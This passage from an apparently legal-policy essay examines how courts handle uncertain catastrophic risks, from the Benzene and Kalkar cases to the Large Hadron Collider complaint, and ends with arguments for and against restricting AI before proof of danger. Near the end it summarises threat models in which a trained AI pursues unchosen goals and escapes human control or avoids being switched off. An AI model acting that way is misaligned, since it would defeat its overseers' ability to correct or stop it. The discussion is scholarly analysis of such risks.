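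The majority considered weighing conflicting evidence a policy judgment that Congress had entrusted to the agency. In the dog cases of 2002, the German Federal Administrative Court left the same judgment to parliament. The two positions are compatible because Congress had passed a statute that authorised precaution and Lower Saxony's parliament had not.

Four years later, in the Benzene case, the U.S. Supreme Court set a minimum for the risk an agency must show. Benzene can cause leukaemia, and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety agency, had cut the limit for benzene in workplace air from ten parts per million to one. OSHA assumed that no level of exposure to a carcinogen was safe, so it required the lowest level that industry could achieve. The Court found the new limit invalid because OSHA had not first shown that the old one left workers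 exposed to a significant risk.

Justice Stevens gave two examples to explain "significant". If the odds are one in a billion that someone will die of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water, the risk is clearly insignificant. If regularly breathing gasoline vapours containing 2 per cent benzene kills one person in a thousand, a reasonable person might well consider the risk significant and act on it. The two risks differ by a factor of a million, and Stevens left it to the agency to decide in the first instance where between them to draw the line. His figures are often quoted, although only three of the nine justices joined that part of the opinion.

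He also placed the burden of proof on the agency, which had to show that it was "at least more likely than not" that long-term exposure posed a significant risk. The harm could be improbable, perhaps one death among a thousand workers, but the agency had to show that the risk was probably that high. The agency did not need scientific certainty, and it could choose cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them.

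OSHA might have met this standard. Industry witnesses testified that, on the most cautious assumptions, existing exposures would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. Over a 45-year working life, that is 15 deaths, or one worker in 2,000, half the risk Stevens thought a reasonable person might act on. But the agency declined to rely on the estimate and said that nobody could quantify the benefits precisely. Stevens expressly left open what findings the evidence could have supported. Justice Powell, who did not join this part of the opinion, added that an agency may rely on expert judgment if no known method can produce a reasonable number. His point matters for AI because there is often no such method for estimating its risks.

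### Whether the harm must be near

The German definition of danger requires harm within a foreseeable time, *Brandenburg* requires imminence, and in *Reserve Mining* the lack of imminence affected only the remedy. The International Court of Justice considered the timing of harm most directly in a dispute about dams on the Danube.

Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed in 1977 to build the dams together. In 1989 Hungary suspended work at Nagymaros, and later abandoned it, arguing among other things that the project threatened Budapest's drinking water. International law excuses a state for breaking a treaty out of necessity if it faces a grave and imminent peril and has no other way to avert it. In *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* (1997) the court held that a mere fear of possible peril is not enough, but that a peril far in the future can count as imminent if the state establishes that it is certain and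 inevitable. Hungary had not established this because the long-term effects were uncertain. It could also have protected the water supply in other ways, such as by treating the water.

A state that pleads necessity is asking to be released from a promise, so the court had good reason to demand near certainty. A legislature regulating a new product can act on less certainty, but the judgment still helps show why it matters how near a harm is. Forecasts usually become less reliable the further ahead they reach, and a distant harm leaves time for milder measures. Justice Brandeis made the second point about speech in 1927, writing that when there is time to expose a falsehood through discussion, the remedy is more speech. If a forecast is reliable and no milder measure will work later, the harm's distance alone is a poor reason to wait.

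For AI, the last moment when a measure can still work may therefore matter more than the date of the harm. Suppose evaluators find a dangerous ability in a model and expect criminals to need six months to exploit it. If the developer runs the model on its own computers, an authority can wait for further tests and still order the developer to shut the service down later. If the developer plans to publish the weights tomorrow, the authority has to decide today, because it cannot recall the copies. This deadline justifies an earlier decision, but it does not make the harm more probable.

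### The break-even probability

Hand also applied his idea to accidents. *The Black Hole Case*, a 2009 law review article by Johnson, traces the legal use of cost-benefit arithmetic to two tugboat cases. In the later case, from 1947, Hand asked whether a shipping line should have kept an attendant on a moored barge. Under his formula, a precaution is required if its burden is less than the probability of the accident multiplied by the loss it would cause.

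A restriction on an AI model rarely removes the whole risk, so the calculation needs one more term. Let *p* be the probability of the harm if nobody intervenes, *L* the loss, *e* the share of the risk that the measure removes, and *C* the cost of the measure. Without the measure, the expected loss is *p·L*. With it, the expected loss falls to (1 − *e*)·*p·L*, but society also pays *C*. The measure is worth taking if

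*e·p·L* > *C*,

and the break-even probability, above which it becomes worthwhile, is *C*/(*e·L*).

Suppose an authority could halve the risk from a model by delaying its release, at a cost of $500 million. The delay breaks even when half the expected loss equals that cost, so the break-even probability of harm is $1 billion divided by the loss if the harm occurs. The table values a life at $10 million for illustration.

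| Possible harm | Loss | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| Economic damage | $1 billion | Certainty |
| 10,000 deaths | $100 billion | 1 per cent |
| 1 million deaths | $10 trillion | 1 in 10,000 |
| 8 billion deaths | $80 quadrillion | About 1 in 80 million |

In each of the last three rows, the expected number of deaths (the probability multiplied by the number of deaths) is 100. The delay prevents half of these, saving 50 expected lives worth $500 million, which equals its cost. Under this formula, the certain death of 100 people is therefore as bad as a 1-in-80-million chance of human extinction.

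In the first three rows, the formula is useful because it makes people state what they disagree about. One official may put the chance of 10,000 deaths at 3 per cent and another at 0.3 per cent, and they can look for evidence that would settle the matter.

The share *e* deserves as much scrutiny as the probability. In *Ethyl* the agency could reduce lead from cars but could do little about lead in food, which was the largest source for most people. Similarly, delaying one model achieves little if attackers can download an equally capable one. If *e* is 5 per cent instead of 50, every break-even probability in the table is ten times higher, and a delay aimed at a harm of 10,000 deaths is worth its cost only if the probability of that harm exceeds 10 per cent. Most of the risk also returns on the day of release if nobody uses the delay to repair the safeguards or warn potential victims.

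### Why the formula fails at the extremes

A probability of 1 in 80 million is roughly that of getting heads on 26 coin tosses in a row. Anyone can work out the odds for a coin, but nobody can tell whether an event that has never happened has a probability of 1 in 80 million or one a thousand times smaller. Yet under the formula, the official must order the delay unless she is more than 99.99999 per cent sure that the catastrophe will not happen. If a stranger tells her that a new spreadsheet program will somehow end the world, she has every reason to disbelieve him, but she can hardly claim to be that certain about something so vague. The formula therefore permits almost any restriction if the stakes are large enough.

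The result also depends heavily on how one values the loss. Johnson shows this with the American judge Richard Posner's calculations about a particle collider on Long Island. Posner priced human extinction at $600 trillion, based on $50,000 per life, and assumed an annual probability of disaster of 1 in 10 million, which gave the collider a net cost of $100 million. When Johnson lowered the value of a life to $35,000 and raised the annual research benefit from $250 million to $350 million, the project showed a net gain of $1.1 billion.

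Johnson then counted every year of life that 6 billion people could enjoy until the sun destroys the Earth, and put the loss at $3.87 septillion, or 387 followed by 22 zeros. At that value, the break-even probability for the $500 million delay would be about one in four quadrillion. If the loss is infinite, any probability above zero is enough to justify the delay. But American common law awards no damages for death itself, so Johnson could also argue, jokingly, that a sufficiently quick end of the world costs nothing.

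Many AI researchers put the probability of an AI catastrophe far above 1 in 80 million. If they are right, a costly delay easily passes the test, and the case for it does not depend on tiny probabilities. The dispute is then about whether evidence supports their estimates, which the formula cannot settle.

### Limits on the formula

The authority can avoid extreme results by capping the loss. If it counts any loss above $10 trillion as $10 trillion, the break-even probability in the example never falls below 1 in 10,000. A cap has some appeal because nobody can say what the end of humanity is worth in dollars. But a hard cap at that level treats the death of a million people and the death of everyone as equally bad, which few would accept. A softer version gives each additional loss gradually less weight, but someone has to choose how quickly the weight falls, and that choice can determine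 the result.

Another approach is to ignore probabilities below a fixed floor. Chief Justice Burger took a similar view in the Benzene case, writing that regulators may leave minimal risks alone and that "Perfect safety is a chimera". Stevens's one-in-a-billion risk from a drink of water seems like a natural floor.

His odds apply to each person separately, however, so they don't transfer directly to a catastrophe that could kill everyone. If each of 8 billion people ran an independent one-in-a-billion risk of death, the expected death toll would be eight, and humanity would continue. A one-in-a-billion chance that everyone dies together has the same expected death toll, but it also risks the loss of all future generations. Someone who cares about that loss has a reason to set a lower probability floor for shared risks than for individual ones.

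Floors have a further problem when decisions repeat. Suppose an authority ignores any risk below 1 in 100,000 and approves 1,000 models, each with an independent risk of 1 in 200,000. Every approval respects the floor, but the combined risk is about 1 in 200. The authority would need to limit the total risk over a period, and it should set that limit before a controversial case arrives. Safety engineers in industries such as aviation and nuclear power already do something similar. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes how they identify hazards and set an acceptable level of risk as part of managing a system throughout its life.

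**Counting the harms of the restriction.** The cost *C* should include more than the developer's lost revenue. In *Reserve Mining* the workers' union argued that long unemployment might damage families' health more certainly than the water would, and the appeals court found this somewhat persuasive. In the Benzene case Powell warned that an agency that ignores costs will spend too much on some hazards and leave people less safe overall. Delaying an AI model may likewise deprive doctors of a useful tool, or stop defenders from finding security flaws before attackers do. If the delay in the example also caused 50 expected deaths, its cost would double to $1 billion, and the break-even probability for 10,000 deaths would rise from 1 to 2 per cent.

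Ordinary costs make little difference when the possible harm is extinction. Even if the delay cost a thousand times as much, a 1-in-80,000 chance of extinction would justify it. The calculation changes more if the restriction could itself contribute to a catastrophe. For example, the delayed model might have helped stop a deadly pandemic, or a less careful developer might take the lead. If restricting and not restricting both carry a tiny chance of the same enormous loss, the result depends on which chance is larger, and neither can be measured. An official can then use the formula to justify either choice, depending on which scenario they heard first.

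The authority also needs a minimum standard of evidence that does not fall as the stakes rise. Caps, floors and a fuller count of costs all help, but they don't test whether the probability used in the calculation is credible. Courts have come close to such a standard in different ways. In 2006 the German judges required specific facts even for the gravest harm, and in 2010 the Federal Constitutional Court took a similar position when it rejected a complaint about a particle collider. Stevens accepted that a low probability of death could be a significant risk, but required evidence that such a risk more likely than not existed.

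A 1 per cent chance that an AI model will cause 10,000 deaths can justify a delay if tests of the model and experience with attackers support a probability of about that size. If the probability is only a guess, raising the possible death toll to 8 billion does not make it any better supported.

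## Testing a warning of unprecedented catastrophe

If a disaster has never happened, nobody can estimate its probability from past cases. An authority warned of such a disaster has to judge the reasoning behind the warning, often in a field where only specialists can follow the details. German courts faced this problem with nuclear reactors in the 1970s and 1980s, and again in 2010, when a woman asked the Federal Constitutional Court to protect the Earth from a particle collider.

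### The fast breeder at Kalkar

A fast breeder is a nuclear reactor that makes more fuel than it uses by turning uranium into plutonium. In December 1972 the licensing authorities granted the first partial permit to build one at Kalkar, in North Rhine-Westphalia. The owner of a farm within a mile of the site sued, and the lawsuit led to the Bundesverfassungsgericht's *Kalkar Case 1* (1978).

The first court dismissed the claim, but the appeals court in Münster thought plutonium had such grave implications for public safety and citizens' rights that parliament had to set more concrete rules. According to *Constitutionality of section 7 of the Atomic Energy Act* (1978), the appeals court considered the Act incompatible with the separation of powers and parliamentary democracy to the extent that the Act let the authorities license fast breeders, so it referred the question to the Constitutional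 Court.

On 8 August 1978 the Constitutional Court upheld the act, which required every precaution necessary in the light of existing science and technology. The judges interpreted this strictly, to mean that the authorities may license a reactor only if harm to life, health and property can be "practically ruled out" (translation from *Constitution and Laws*, a page by the German environment ministry, BMUV). The risk that remains is called residual risk.

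The court also explained why it did not demand complete certainty. People mostly predict harm from how often similar harm has occurred before. Where they lack that experience, as with a new type of reactor, they must rely on simulations. Both methods produce approximate knowledge that new experience may correct. A legislature that had to rule out every possible harm with absolute certainty could permit hardly any technology.

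The judges said that the probability of an accident must be as low as possible, and lower still for graver kinds of harm, but they attached no number to "practically ruled out". They compared the Atomic Energy Act with weaker standards in other statutes. If a statute refers to generally recognised technical rules, an authority only has to find out what most practitioners think, and such rules lag behind new technology. The Atomic Energy Act also refers to the state of science, so if scientists consider a precaution necessary and engineers cannot yet build it, the authority must refuse the licence.

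The court held that only the legislature could decide whether Germany should use nuclear energy at all, because the decision affects citizens' freedom and living conditions so widely. Parliament had made that decision by passing the act. Parliament could leave the detailed assessment of risks to the executive, which can adjust safety measures faster. It could even let the authorities refuse a licence to an applicant who met every condition, in case something unforeseen arose in such a new and hazardous field.

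The appeals judges had also feared that the industrial use of fast breeders would endanger individual freedoms. The Bundesverfassungsgericht declined to take evidence on this, because Kalkar was only a prototype and the answer depended on future politics. But it held that the state must make every effort to recognise possible dangers in time. If the responsible political bodies later saw some probability of such dangers, the legislature would have to act.

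The builders finished the reactor in 1985, but it never operated. The governing party in North Rhine-Westphalia had turned against nuclear power, and the operators could not obtain the final licence, as *Der Schnelle Brüter SNR 300 im Auf und Ab seiner Geschichte* recounts. The project ended in March 1991. The Constitutional Court had decided only that the law permitted such a reactor, so politicians could still reject it.

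### When science can neither affirm nor deny a cause

Everyone in the Kalkar case agreed that radioactivity kills, but sometimes experts do not know whether a suspected cause leads to harm. The Federal Administrative Court addressed this uncertainty in its judgment of 19 December 1985 on the first partial licence for a nuclear power station at Wyhl, in Baden-Württemberg. It held that the precaution required by the Atomic Energy Act extends to possible harm even when the only reason it cannot be ruled out is that science can neither confirm nor deny certain causal links. The licensing authority therefore could not rely on engineering experience alone, and also had to consider protection against hazards that so far existed only in theory and calculation.

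The court called such a gap a suspicion of danger or a "potential for concern". Unlike the police act in the dog cases, the Atomic Energy Act required precaution, so an open scientific question counted against the operator.

Taken literally, the Wyhl formula has no limit, because science can neither affirm nor deny a great many things. It was workable because it applied to plants that undoubtedly contained lethal material, and because the court left the executive to assess scientific disputes. Judges were to check that assessment without replacing it with their own. *Biblis Klagebegruendung*, Rülle-Hengesbach's brief for the plaintiffs in a case about the Biblis nuclear plant, quotes a letter from February 2008 in which the court hearing the case still relied on the Wyhl judgment.

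### A complaint against the end of the world

The Large Hadron Collider is a ring-shaped tunnel near Geneva, 27 kilometres around and about 100 metres underground. The European research organisation CERN built it to collide two beams of protons at almost the speed of light. CERN first ran it at an energy of about 2 teraelectronvolts and planned to reach 14, far more than any earlier laboratory experiment.

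According to one theory of gravity, particle collisions above a certain energy could create miniature black holes, which are extremely compressed matter. Under some conditions, a black hole pulls in the matter around it and grows. A German citizen living in Zurich, some 220 kilometres from CERN, feared that such a black hole would destroy the Earth, in the worst case within five years. She asked the administrative court in Cologne to make the German government intervene, since Germany was one of CERN's 20 member states. She wanted the government to press CERN to limit the collision energy to a level that older accelerators had already used, until someone refuted her warning empirically. She lost in Cologne and on appeal in Münster, then went to the Constitutional Court.

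The Bundesverfassungsgericht (2010) summarised what physicists had replied to such fears. They had four arguments, and each was meant to hold even if the one before it failed:

- The collisions might not create any black holes, although physicists would have welcomed them.
- Any black hole that did appear would evaporate at once, as the physicist Stephen Hawking's theory predicts.
- Even a stable one would do no harm, because cosmic rays have always caused the same kind of collision in the atmosphere and the Earth has survived.
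- White dwarfs and neutron stars, which are extremely dense, could not exist if miniature black holes were able to destroy celestial bodies.

The argument from cosmic rays had a gap. A black hole made by a cosmic ray would pass straight through the Earth, while one made in the collider, where two beams meet head-on, might be slow enough to stay. *Law and the end of the world* (Cartlidge, 2010) describes how the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano addressed this by calculating that certain white dwarfs are dense enough to trap even the fast black holes. Astronomers can see such stars, so either the black holes do not form or they do no damage.

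On 18 February 2010 a chamber of the Constitutional Court refused to hear the complaint because the woman had not shown that the state might have violated its duty to protect her life. The judges did not require her to wait for a full trial first, because the collider would have reached the energy she feared before any final judgment, and if she was right, she would have lost her rights for good. Both sides of an argument about catastrophe can quote the judges' explanation of the state's duty.

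They began from the duty of all public authorities to protect life, to which the sliding scale applies. When many people could suffer severe harm, a recognisable tendency towards that harm is in principle enough to oblige the state to act. If a scientific project might have consequences of apocalyptic extent, these must be practically excluded according to the state of science and technology, as at Kalkar. The state must take suitable precautions without waiting for proof if scientists are discussing a comprehensible possibility of catastrophe, or at least cannot completely exclude it. If the state is helping to create the risk, it must stop doing so.

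The state also has to look for such possibilities. The Bundesverfassungsgericht held that authorities bear a heightened responsibility when they enter unexplored scientific territory. They must gather information as broadly as possible, exhaust the available sources of knowledge and have experts assess the risk.

But the right to life does not entitle anyone to have every conceivable risk excluded, and the state does not have to refute every warning by experiment. Anyone who warns of a harm must first explain coherently how it could come about. The judges said that without this minimum, authorities could not tell the warnings they have to pursue from irrelevant prophecies. Pointing to a few isolated warnings is not enough, nor is demanding that the state disprove them. Any risk beyond reasonable doubt of this kind is residual risk.

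The complaint did not establish reasonable doubt, which requires the warner at least to address the counterarguments and, in an advanced science, to argue at a certain professional level. A general distrust of the laws of physics is not enough. The woman had also introduced ideas of her own, such as an "atto-quasar", that she admitted nobody had published or worked out even in outline. Part of her reasoning was circular, since she cited the disasters she had warned of as grounds for calling the experiments dangerous. If courts accepted such reasoning, anyone could stop any research project by writing a warning to fit it.

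The size of the supposed disaster did not lower these requirements. The lethal material at Kalkar undoubtedly existed, and the court had to decide whether engineers could control it. In the collider case, the existence of the hazard was in dispute.

The judges then reviewed the government's scientific assessment, which had concluded that the collider posed no danger. The government had to consider every defensible scientific view but did not have to follow each one, and courts could check its assessment without settling the scientific dispute themselves. Even the minority of scientists who thought a disaster possible claimed only that nobody had refuted their models, which depended on many uncertain premises. Most scientists ruled out those premises and considered the scenarios refuted. The judges held that an unrefuted theory does not by itself raise objective doubts, because physicists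 argue constantly and research would otherwise be impossible.

The AFP news report *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010) has a misleading headline. The court asked the woman only for a coherent explanation of how the experiments could, at least hypothetically, lead to the disaster, which is a far lower standard than proof that the world would end.

It is less clear how the two parts of the reasoning fit together, since a catastrophe that specialists cannot completely exclude triggers duties but a theory that nobody has refuted does not. The best reading is that the possibility must follow from premises that science currently accepts. If experts start from those premises, examine the proposed chain of events and still cannot rule out the catastrophe, the state has to respond. It does not have to respond if the warning depends on new physics whose only merit is that nobody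 has disproved it.

This leaves open what happens when a field is seriously divided, because most physicists in this case agreed. The decision is also weaker authority than Kalkar, since it came from a chamber rather than the full senate. The complaint was inadmissible, so the judges could have rejected it without their remarks about apocalyptic harm.

### Whether to trust the experts

Opponents of the collider also sued in Switzerland, in Hawaii and at the European Court of Human Rights. The Swiss case failed because CERN is immune from legal process in its host countries. In Hawaii, Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner sued the US Department of Energy, which had helped to fund the machine. Wagner had previously tried to stop a collider on Long Island. Cartlidge reports that the federal court dismissed *Sancho v. Department of Energy* in 2008 because American funding and participation did not give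 it jurisdiction under the environmental law the plaintiffs had invoked. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in August 2010, but because Wagner's speculative fear of future harm gave him no standing to sue.

The appeals court's reason resembles the German one, but the American judges never discussed what would make such a fear more than speculative. In *The Black Hole Case*, Johnson argued that courts should not avoid the question. He admitted that a judge cannot check the physics, but argued that a judge can examine the people who did it and the conditions under which they worked. He proposed looking for weak theoretical foundations, mistakes in the scientific work, credulity or neglect, and bias.

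He had some historical examples to draw on. The Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test in 1954 was about three times as powerful as physicists at Los Alamos had predicted, because they had overlooked the effect of lithium-7. The collider's own safety case had also changed over the years. Before the Long Island machine started in 2000, a committee said it was not powerful enough to create black holes. In 2002 Giddings suggested that the new collider might create them if space has extra dimensions. A CERN committee agreed in 2003 that black holes were possible but said they would evaporate. When some physicists doubted that they would, CERN set up another panel, which relied on the argument about white dwarfs.

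The conclusion stayed the same each time while the reasons for it changed, which might make a judge suspicious. A more favourable reading is that the safety case improved in response to criticism, and such a case deserves more trust than one that nobody has criticised. Giddings had raised the original difficulty himself, and the last argument depends much less on untested theory than the earlier ones because it starts from stars that astronomers can observe.

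Johnson's point about independence is stronger. All but one member of the 2003 committee came from outside CERN, while the later panel had only one outsider. CERN replied that its analysis had gone through peer review and that a policy committee of outside scientists had endorsed it. John Ellis, a CERN theorist on the panel, told Cartlidge that such reviews were "a foregone conclusion". He meant that the cosmic-ray argument answers every new speculation. He may well be right, but the remark would not reassure a judge who wanted an open inquiry. The German judges did not examine who had written the safety studies.

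Expert error matters most when experts claim that a probability is extremely small. Suppose they calculate a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster, and one such calculation in 1,000 contains a serious mistake. If theirs does, the true chance might be 1 in 10,000. The possibility of a mistake then adds 1/1,000 × 1/10,000, or 1 in 10 million, to the overall probability. That is a hundred times the experts' figure, so their reliability affects the overall probability more than the precise size of their estimate does.

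The chance of a hidden mistake is usually only a guess, so Johnson's questions are a better reason to commission a second, independent assessment than to order a ban. The physicist Adrian Kent, who had found flaws in earlier safety reports, similarly proposed having independent experts assess an experiment before anyone builds it, rather than a panel formed once the press takes an interest.

Ellis objected that a court cannot avoid asking whether the science is right. Don Lincoln, a physicist at the American laboratory Fermilab, feared that eloquence would count for more than facts in a trial. Both objections have merit, because a panel's independence does not guarantee that it is right, nor does bias prove it wrong. A judge can examine the experts to decide how much weight their agreement deserves, but someone still has to examine the argument itself.

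### Antibiotics in animal feed

In all these cases somebody wanted the state to be stricter, but in *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (T-13/99) a company complained that the European Union had been too strict. Farmers were adding small amounts of the antibiotic virginiamycin to feed to make animals grow faster. Some scientists feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass that resistance to bacteria in people, so that doctors could no longer treat patients with related drugs.

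Denmark banned the additive in January 1998. The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition reviewed the Danish evidence and concluded that the additive posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark. In December the Council, which represents the member states' governments, withdrew the additive's authorisation anyway, and Pfizer, the world's only producer, sued.

The General Court, then called the Court of First Instance, upheld the ban on 11 September 2002. It held that the institutions may act before a risk is fully apparent and without conclusive evidence for it. But they may not act on a purely hypothetical risk or on conjecture that lacks scientific support, and the data available when they decide must adequately back up the risk. The institutions also may not ban a product simply because nobody can show that its risk is zero, since no product could pass that test.

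An institution may depart from its expert committee's opinion, as the Council had done, but it must then give reasons of a comparable scientific level. The Council could point to reports from several national and international bodies, and it could use the committee's findings while rejecting its conclusion. The court also expected scientific advice to be excellent, independent and transparent.

The warning about virginiamycin was easier to test than the warning about black holes because scientists could study resistant bacteria in animals, how they reached people, and how resistance passed between bacteria. They disagreed about how often the whole chain would occur and how much harm it would do. Nobody had observed a black hole from a collider, let alone one that grew. People can have evidence about some of the steps that lead to a disaster even if the disaster as a whole is unprecedented,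 and precaution differs from conjecture because it rests on such evidence.

### Five questions for a warning

An authority can turn these cases into five questions:

1. What chain of events leads from the activity to the catastrophe, and can other people check it?
2. Who in the field supports the warning, and on the basis of what published work?
3. Why do most specialists disagree, if they do, and has the warner answered them?
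4. Who assessed the safety, and what did they stand to gain or lose?
5. Who is imposing the risk, and on whom?

Under the collider decision, the state has no duty to refute a warning that lacks a checkable chain of events, however large the supposed harm. The warner must say what would happen at each step and which steps are uncertain, so that others know what to investigate, but the chain need not be complete or proven. Arguments about loss of control of AI must pass the same test, and Johnson named artificial intelligence as a field where courts might need his method.

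The number of specialists who support a warning should not decide how seriously it is taken. One specialist's published calculation that nobody can fault may deserve more attention than a petition with a thousand signatures. In 2002 a single paper by Giddings showed a gap in the earlier safety argument. Some of the people who gave warnings in the Karlsruhe case had scientific training, but the judges were more interested in what they had worked out than in their training.

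The majority's reasons matter because "most experts disagree" can mean several things. Most physicists had examined the black-hole scenario and thought it refuted. In another field, most experts may never have examined the question, or may think the harm possible but unlikely. Only the first kind of disagreement comes close to a practical exclusion of harm. If most experts have not examined the question, the state should have someone do so, as the court's duty to exhaust the sources of knowledge also implies.

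Assessors who work for the organisation whose project they are assessing may still reach the correct conclusion, but an authority has good reason to seek a second opinion from people with no stake in the project. Such people can be hard to find in a small field where nearly every expert depends on the same few laboratories. CERN claimed that half the world's particle physicists came to it for their research. An authority may then have to pay outsiders to learn the subject, or hire experts from a neighbouring discipline. Astronomers, for example, could check the claims about white dwarfs.

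The state's duties depend partly on who creates the risk. Under the collider decision, the state must take precautions against a substantiated catastrophic risk created by others, and must not create one itself. The judges did not decide how far this extends to an international organisation that Germany belongs to. It also matters who bears the risk and what they get in return. Wallenfels (2023), in *Gefahr und allgemeines Lebensrisiko*, points out that German law tolerates injuries from fireworks on New Year's Eve although they are almost certain to occur. She concludes that the sliding scale alone cannot explain which risks the law accepts, and that context must also count. People who light rockets have at least chosen to do so, whereas people living near a reactor have made no comparable choice, and no one can avoid a risk to the whole planet.

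### Having to act and being allowed to act

The woman from Zurich wanted to force an unwilling government to intervene. This is difficult in Germany, because the state violates its duty to protect life only if it has done nothing or if its measures are plainly unsuitable or wholly inadequate. The court therefore did not decide whether the government could have intervened of its own accord. The decision would not have prevented German delegates from arguing for a lower energy in CERN's council.

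Opponents of regulation therefore overreach if they cite the case to show that a state may not respond to speculative warnings. When a state wants to restrict researchers or companies, they have rights too, such as academic freedom or freedom to trade, and the court must ask whether the restriction has a legal basis and is proportionate. *Pfizer* is the better precedent for that question. The German parliament has considerable discretion over such restrictions, as the Constitutional Court confirmed for genetic engineering in November 2010.

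The requirement that apocalyptic harm be practically excluded describes what the state owes its citizens. An agency would make the opposite mistake if it derived from this duty a power to shut down a laboratory. In the Kalkar case, the power to refuse a licence came from the Atomic Energy Act. Without such a statute, an authority still needs a danger forecast before it can act, even when the warning is coherent and respected scientists share it.

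## Arguments for and against acting early on AI catastrophe

Some AI researchers want governments to restrict certain models before anyone can prove that they are dangerous. These researchers describe how AI could cause a catastrophe and give several reasons not to wait for proof. The reasons support different measures, and an official may accept some of the reasons and reject others.

### The case for restricting models before proof

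In his 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom generalises the argument by comparing invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and people cannot put a ball back. Bostrom's main example is the atomic bomb, which requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both of which are hard to make. If a battery, a piece of metal and some glass had been enough, no government could have protected its cities.

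Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless states become far better at policing individuals and cooperating with each other. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population. He considers the hypothesis an open question, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The hypothesis does not identify which technology would be responsible, so applying it to AI requires further premises.

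Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue for acting early in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Developers adjust billions of numbers until a model performs well in training, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. Nobody chooses its goals directly, and good behaviour in training is compatible with many different goals. A system far more capable than people would pursue whatever goals it ended up with, and it could pursue them better if nobody were able to switch it off. Yudkowsky and Soares expect everyone to die as a result and want a worldwide halt to the development of such systems.

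One argument for acting early is that the usual way of making technology safer might fail with AI. When an aircraft crashes, investigators find the cause and engineers improve the next design. AI developers can practise only on systems too weak to escape human control, and the first system strong enough to escape would already have to be safe. If this is right, a government cannot wait for the first accident. But this argument addresses only the danger of waiting, and the probability of an accident depends on the earlier steps about training and goals.

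Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the Turing Award, draws a narrower conclusion from similar fears. In a February 2025 paper, he and his colleagues traced the danger mainly to AI agents, systems that plan and act to achieve goals. They invoked the precautionary principle and proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict without pursuing goals. A legislator persuaded by Bengio could restrict how independently a system acts and leave other uses alone.

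AI abilities may also appear faster than rules can follow. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio chairs and more than 100 experts helped to write, recommends no particular policy. In it, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably and that tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in practice. Their figures for programming show fast growth but no sudden leap. AI agents could reliably complete some tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier.

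Fast growth in AI capabilities can surprise a regulator as much as a sudden leap can. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) asked experts whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a short list of famous mathematics problems. The median expert gave this a 60 per cent chance of happening by 2040. In November 2026, mathematicians had an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is on the list.

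**Irreversible release.** A developer who publishes a model's weights cannot recall them. Bengio and colleagues add that users can remove such a model's safeguards more easily and run it where nobody is monitoring, but they also see large benefits for research and for people with few resources. The Centre for Future Generations concludes in *Beyond the binary* that developers should publish weights only when credible evidence shows they can mitigate the risks. This premise is the most solid because it depends on how files work rather than on a theory about future AI. It is also the narrowest, since it gives no reason to restrict a hosted model.

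Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. Bostrom thinks a few spectacular disasters would create the political will for almost any countermeasure, but that this will may never appear without them.

Forecasters expect smaller disasters. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that by the end of 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. Some participants thought such events would prompt protective rules before anything worse happened. Such rules would help against a worse disaster of the same kind, but governments might learn little about loss of control from, for example, a cyberattack that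 kills hospital patients.

**Who bears the risk.** The last premise is that developers have too little incentive to slow down for safety, because a developer that does so loses ground to competitors while everyone shares the benefit. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts rated users and the general public as most vulnerable to AI risks, and developers and governments as most responsible for dealing with them. Liability law ordinarily corrects such incentives after harm occurs, but a company cannot pay for damage that exceeds everything it owns. The same is true of many polluters, though, and states usually respond with standards and insurance requirements before they consider a ban.

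### Reasons to hold back

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did, because organisations have to rebuild their work around a new technology before it has much effect. Institutions are slowest to adopt AI where mistakes are dangerous, so people can learn from failures in safer settings first. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that intelligence alone doesn't confer power, because a system can do only what its access, money and permissions allow, and people can withhold those. They would rather make society more resilient, for example by securing critical infrastructure, than try to keep powerful models from most people.

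The evidence on whether AI adoption is slow is mixed. Bengio and colleagues report that the share of American workers using general-purpose AI rose from 30 per cent in December 2024 to 46 per cent by the middle of 2025. But reported use ranged from 18 per cent in the information sector to 1.4 per cent in construction and agriculture. Slow adoption also gives less protection against a model that causes harm inside the company that built it, because such harm does not depend on whether other organisations have adopted the model.

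The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has a more general objection to precaution. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), he argued that a strong precautionary principle forbids everything, including precautions, because regulation creates risks too. For example, banning a new drug prevents its side effects but leaves people to die of the disease it would have treated. But in *Averting Catastrophe* (2021), he accepted that a government may sensibly eliminate the worst outcome when nobody can assign probabilities and the precaution does not require giving up too much. By that standard, the case for restricting AI early depends largely on how much society would give up.

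The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* estimates what people might lose from slower AI progress. The median expert expects tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 1.65 million people in 2050 if AI progresses slowly and 500,000 if it progresses rapidly. Experts also expect American life expectancy in 2100 to be 85 years with slow progress and 95 with rapid progress.

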